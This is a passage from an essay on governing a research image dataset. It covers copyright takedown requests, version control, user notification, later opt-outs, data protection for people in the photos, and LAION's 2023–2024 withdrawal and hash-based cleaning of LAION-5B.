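Suppose a photographer in Sheffield writes to Leeds in March 2028. She has found 350 of her pictures in the storm list and wants Leeds to delete them, retrain the classifier and notify everyone who has a copy.

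LAION's handling of Robert Kneschke's complaint is an example of what to avoid. LAION replied that it held only links, and when he objected, its lawyers billed him €887 for making an unjustified claim, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023). TechnoLlama, a law blog, says the bill finally led him to sue. The lawyers were right that the list contained no pictures, but he plainly wanted LAION to stop using his work, and removing his links would have taken little effort.

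LAION still refuses to remove links in response to copyright complaints. In its published answers, it relies on Article 3 of the DSM Directive and section 60d of the German Copyright Act, and claims that these provisions allow any organisation to publish links for research. But Article 3 doesn't authorise publication, so LAION's right to keep a link depends on the separate rules for links, which don't protect a link to a copy that LAION knows is unauthorised.

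Leeds should first verify the claim. It could ask the photographer for the original camera files of ten pictures chosen at random, and for confirmation that she hasn't sold the copyright. The judges in Kneschke's case accepted similar evidence. Asking for a registration certificate would be pointless because the UK has no copyright register.

Next, Leeds has to identify the rows. It can find some of them from the addresses in her letter, and it can find resized copies on other websites by comparing perceptual hashes of her pictures with those in the list. She can calculate the hashes herself if she doesn't want to send Leeds any more photographs. Leeds finds 362 rows, because 12 of the 350 pictures appear at two addresses.

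| Where the links lead | Rows | Does copyright law require removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own website | 210 | No |
| Newspapers that had her permission | 96 | No |
| Websites that copied her pictures without permission | 38 | Yes, once Leeds knows |
| A newspaper that employed her and owns the copyright | 18 | No, and only the newspaper could complain |

I think Leeds should remove all 344 rows for pictures she owns, although it could keep all but the 38 unauthorised copies. The 344 rows make up less than 0.2% of the list. She could break the links to her own site by moving the pictures, but it seems unreasonable to make her rebuild her website to get out of someone else's dataset.

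One complaint of this size doesn't justify limiting removals to those the law requires. Voluntary removals could still skew the collection. If professional photographers asked for their links to be removed and councils didn't, the list would gradually lose its best pictures of wrecked homes. That would matter if 20,000 rows were affected, and Leeds might then have to adopt the stricter policy.

Leeds should release version 1.1, with 199,656 rows, and take version 1.0 off the download page. It can keep one private copy of the old list to check earlier results. If 35 of the deleted pictures were in the test set of 20,000, removing them would change an accuracy of 92% by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but researchers still need to know which version produced a score. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), people may use different versions of a dataset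 interchangeably if the versions don't have distinct numbers.

The page should also explain what changed and why. When Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, it told a journalist that "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website was left with only filler text. Peng and colleagues think this lack of clarity contributed to people continuing to use the dataset. A notice for the storm list could give the date, the reason and the IDs of the 344 deleted rows, so that people with version 1.0 can find the files.

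Leeds can notify only the users it knows about when it removes a link. *BabelFake* (2026), a dataset of real and faked recordings of people, solves this by keeping a list of everyone who receives it. If a participant withdraws, the team will notify those researchers, whose agreements require them to delete the data. Anonymous downloads make this impossible. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets, and nobody could contact everyone who downloaded them. Leeds could ask users for an email address without vetting them, and publish a file of removed IDs that their software checks before each download.

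The message should ask users to delete the pictures, but it shouldn't claim that every user has to. The PhD student in York, for example, may still be entitled to keep her copies under section 29A.

Finally, Leeds should record when the letter arrived, what evidence came with it, which rows the team deleted and whom the team told. It should also keep the hashes of the deleted pictures. Otherwise, when the team collects more photographs for version 2.0, its software may well find the same 350 and put them back.

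Leeds can refuse the photographer's other requests. Section 29A lets it keep its own research copies without her consent, and she has no copyright claim over the classifier if its weights aren't a copy. About 315 of the 180,000 training pictures were hers, so retraining without them would probably make no noticeable difference.

### What Leeds knows after reading the letter

Once the letter arrives, Leeds knows that the 38 links lead to unauthorised copies, and that knowledge matters under *GS Media*. Leeds may have had a good defence before then, but it will have a poor one if the links are still there three months later.

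No rule gives Leeds a fixed number of days to investigate. It could hide the disputed rows at once and restore any that turn out to be lawful, which is much safer than leaving them up while a committee decides. If all 38 copies are on two wallpaper sites, Leeds should also check its other links to them, since it now has a reason to distrust those sites.

A vague letter can matter too. If the photographer gives only her name and writes "remove everything of mine", she hasn't identified any unauthorised copy. But Leeds can search its credits column and image folder, so a court may have little sympathy if Leeds does nothing.

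The letter doesn't make the other 306 links to her pictures unlawful, even if it wrongly calls those copies unauthorised, because she or a newspaper with her permission posted them. But if she also tells Leeds that a particular UK start-up is copying her work without a licence, any Leeds researcher who keeps helping that start-up will find it much harder to deny knowing about the unlicensed copying.

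### Opt-outs declared after collection

The photographer might add a machine-readable opt-out to her website in 2028 instead of writing to Leeds. The opt-out's effect would depend on which copyright exception each user relies on.

| What the later opt-out might affect | Leeds under section 29A, or a research organisation in Hamburg under Article 3 | Company in Hamburg under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
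| Copies already stored | No effect | The original download stays lawful, but making further copies for retraining is doubtful |
| Future downloads | No effect | The company must leave the picture out |
| Classifier already trained | No effect | No effect if the weights aren't a copy |

Article 4 ties the storage period to the needs of the mining, not to the owner's later wishes, though one could argue that a company must delete its stored copy when the owner opts out. The company's position is weaker if it uses the stored copies for a new project. Deleting the owner's pictures before the next training run would avoid the dispute.

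Opt-outs don't apply retrospectively, which is hard on photographers who had no reason to think about AI training when they put their work online. Many websites only began restricting AI crawlers in 2023, too late to keep their pictures out of CommonPool. But if opt-outs did apply retrospectively, developers couldn't rely on any finished model. The law lets photographers opt out for the future without undoing developers' past work. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it does little for someone whose pictures are already in hundreds of collections.

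The opt-out doesn't make Leeds's link unlawful either, but the "none found" in its opt-out column is now out of date. Leeds could repeat the checks once a year, publish the results with a date, and tell users to run their own checks.

### People who appear in the photographs

A use allowed by a copyright exception must still comply with data protection law, which protects the people in the pictures. Leeds must follow the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Hamburg the EU version. Article 28 of the DSM Directive requires anyone who processes personal data under that Directive to comply with the GDPR.

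The GDPR covers information about an identifiable living person. Hong and colleagues explain that a photograph of someone's face qualifies even if it is on a public website. A picture of a fallen tree normally doesn't qualify, but a photograph of a house can if the street number is visible and an insurer could learn something about the owner from the label "roof lost". The list's credit column also names thousands of photographers.

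Publishing a link instead of a picture doesn't avoid these rules. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove a link to a page about someone even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. LAION offers a removal form to people who appear in linked pictures, but it used to be more restrictive. In 2022, an artist called Lapine found a photograph of her face in LAION-5B that she had allowed a doctor to take for her medical records. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, LAION at the time considered removal requests only if the image was associated with details such as a name or an address.

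LAION still thinks that a name in a caption isn't personal data if the picture doesn't show that person. This is doubtful, because a caption such as "the wrecked home of Margaret Hill" is clearly about her. Captions also outlast pictures, since CommonPool's list still contained captions for the images that Hong and colleagues could no longer download. Replacing captions with short labels therefore protects residents as well as avoiding copyright problems.

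Leeds needs a legal basis for handling this information. A public university would probably rely on its public task of doing research, while a company would usually have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people affected. The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as a picture of an injured resident. Leeds must also tell people what it is doing with their data. It doesn't have to contact everyone in the 200,000 photographs if that would take disproportionate effort, but it should publish a notice with a contact address.

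If Margaret Hill asks Leeds to delete her data, Leeds normally has a month to respond. It may be able to refuse under a research exemption if deletion would seriously harm the research, but removing one house from 200,000 pictures won't do that. Unlike a copyright opt-out, her request can also cover Leeds's own copy of the photograph. After deleting the data, Leeds must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is another reason for Leeds to know who has the data.

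### The LAION-5B withdrawal

LAION had to make a much more serious removal in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers compared pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view the pictures. They reported the addresses to child protection organisations in the US and Canada. According to 404 Media, the researchers found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

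The confirmed links were about one in every 5.8 million, but LAION withdrew the whole list on 19 December. It told Fortune (2023) that it was acting "in an abundance of caution" to ensure the datasets were safe before republishing them. It also urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspected links. Withdrawing everything was the right decision, because if LAION had quickly published a version without the 1,008 links, anyone with the old list could have found them by comparing the two files.

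LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before they were published. The complaint has some merit, because a private warning would have given LAION time to act before the news drew attention to the list. But LAION's own filters had missed the links, and the list had been available for well over a year.

The cleaning took eight months. LAION (2024) already had hashes of the original pictures, computed in early 2023 to guard against the tampering that Carlini and colleagues had warned about. It compared them with hash lists from Stanford and two child protection charities, the UK's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre. The charities alone supplied 16.2 million hashes. LAION found 2,236 matching links and removed them without opening any.

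LAION then used keywords and a score for sexual content to remove about 65 million more entries, and published the result as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million. People who still have the old list can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because the removed entries include millions of harmless ones. Users must now state their affiliation before downloading either version.

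LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that much higher estimates are therefore wrong. The figure is an upper bound only for material that the charities and Stanford already knew about. The check would also have missed a resized copy of a known image, though the broader filter may have caught it.

The new version also leaves out 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for leading to children's private information. LAION couldn't confirm this for many of the links but removed them all, which is sensible when a mistaken removal loses only one row out of billions. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found pictures of 720 Australian and Brazilian children after reviewing less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 entries. It welcomed the removal, but pointed out that the pictures' influence can't be removed from models trained on the earlier list.

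LAION has never distributed images, but this doesn't justify its claim that it isn't responsible for what its links lead to, because it chose the links and recommended a program for downloading the pictures. David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. In UK law, someone who possesses such an image has a defence if they haven't seen it and have no reason to suspect what it is, but that defence is much harder to use after a public warning.

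Because LAION published only links, no single organisation could delete the pictures for everyone. LAION could correct its list, but every user had to clean their own collection. The storm team is much less likely to find child sexual abuse images among pictures of damaged buildings, but it could still ask the Internet Watch Foundation about a hash check before release. If somebody later reports a link, the team should hide the list and pass on the report without opening the link. It could then remove the link together with 2,000 randomly chosen rows, so that comparing the versions wouldn't reveal which link was reported. This would remove 1% of the dataset's pictures.
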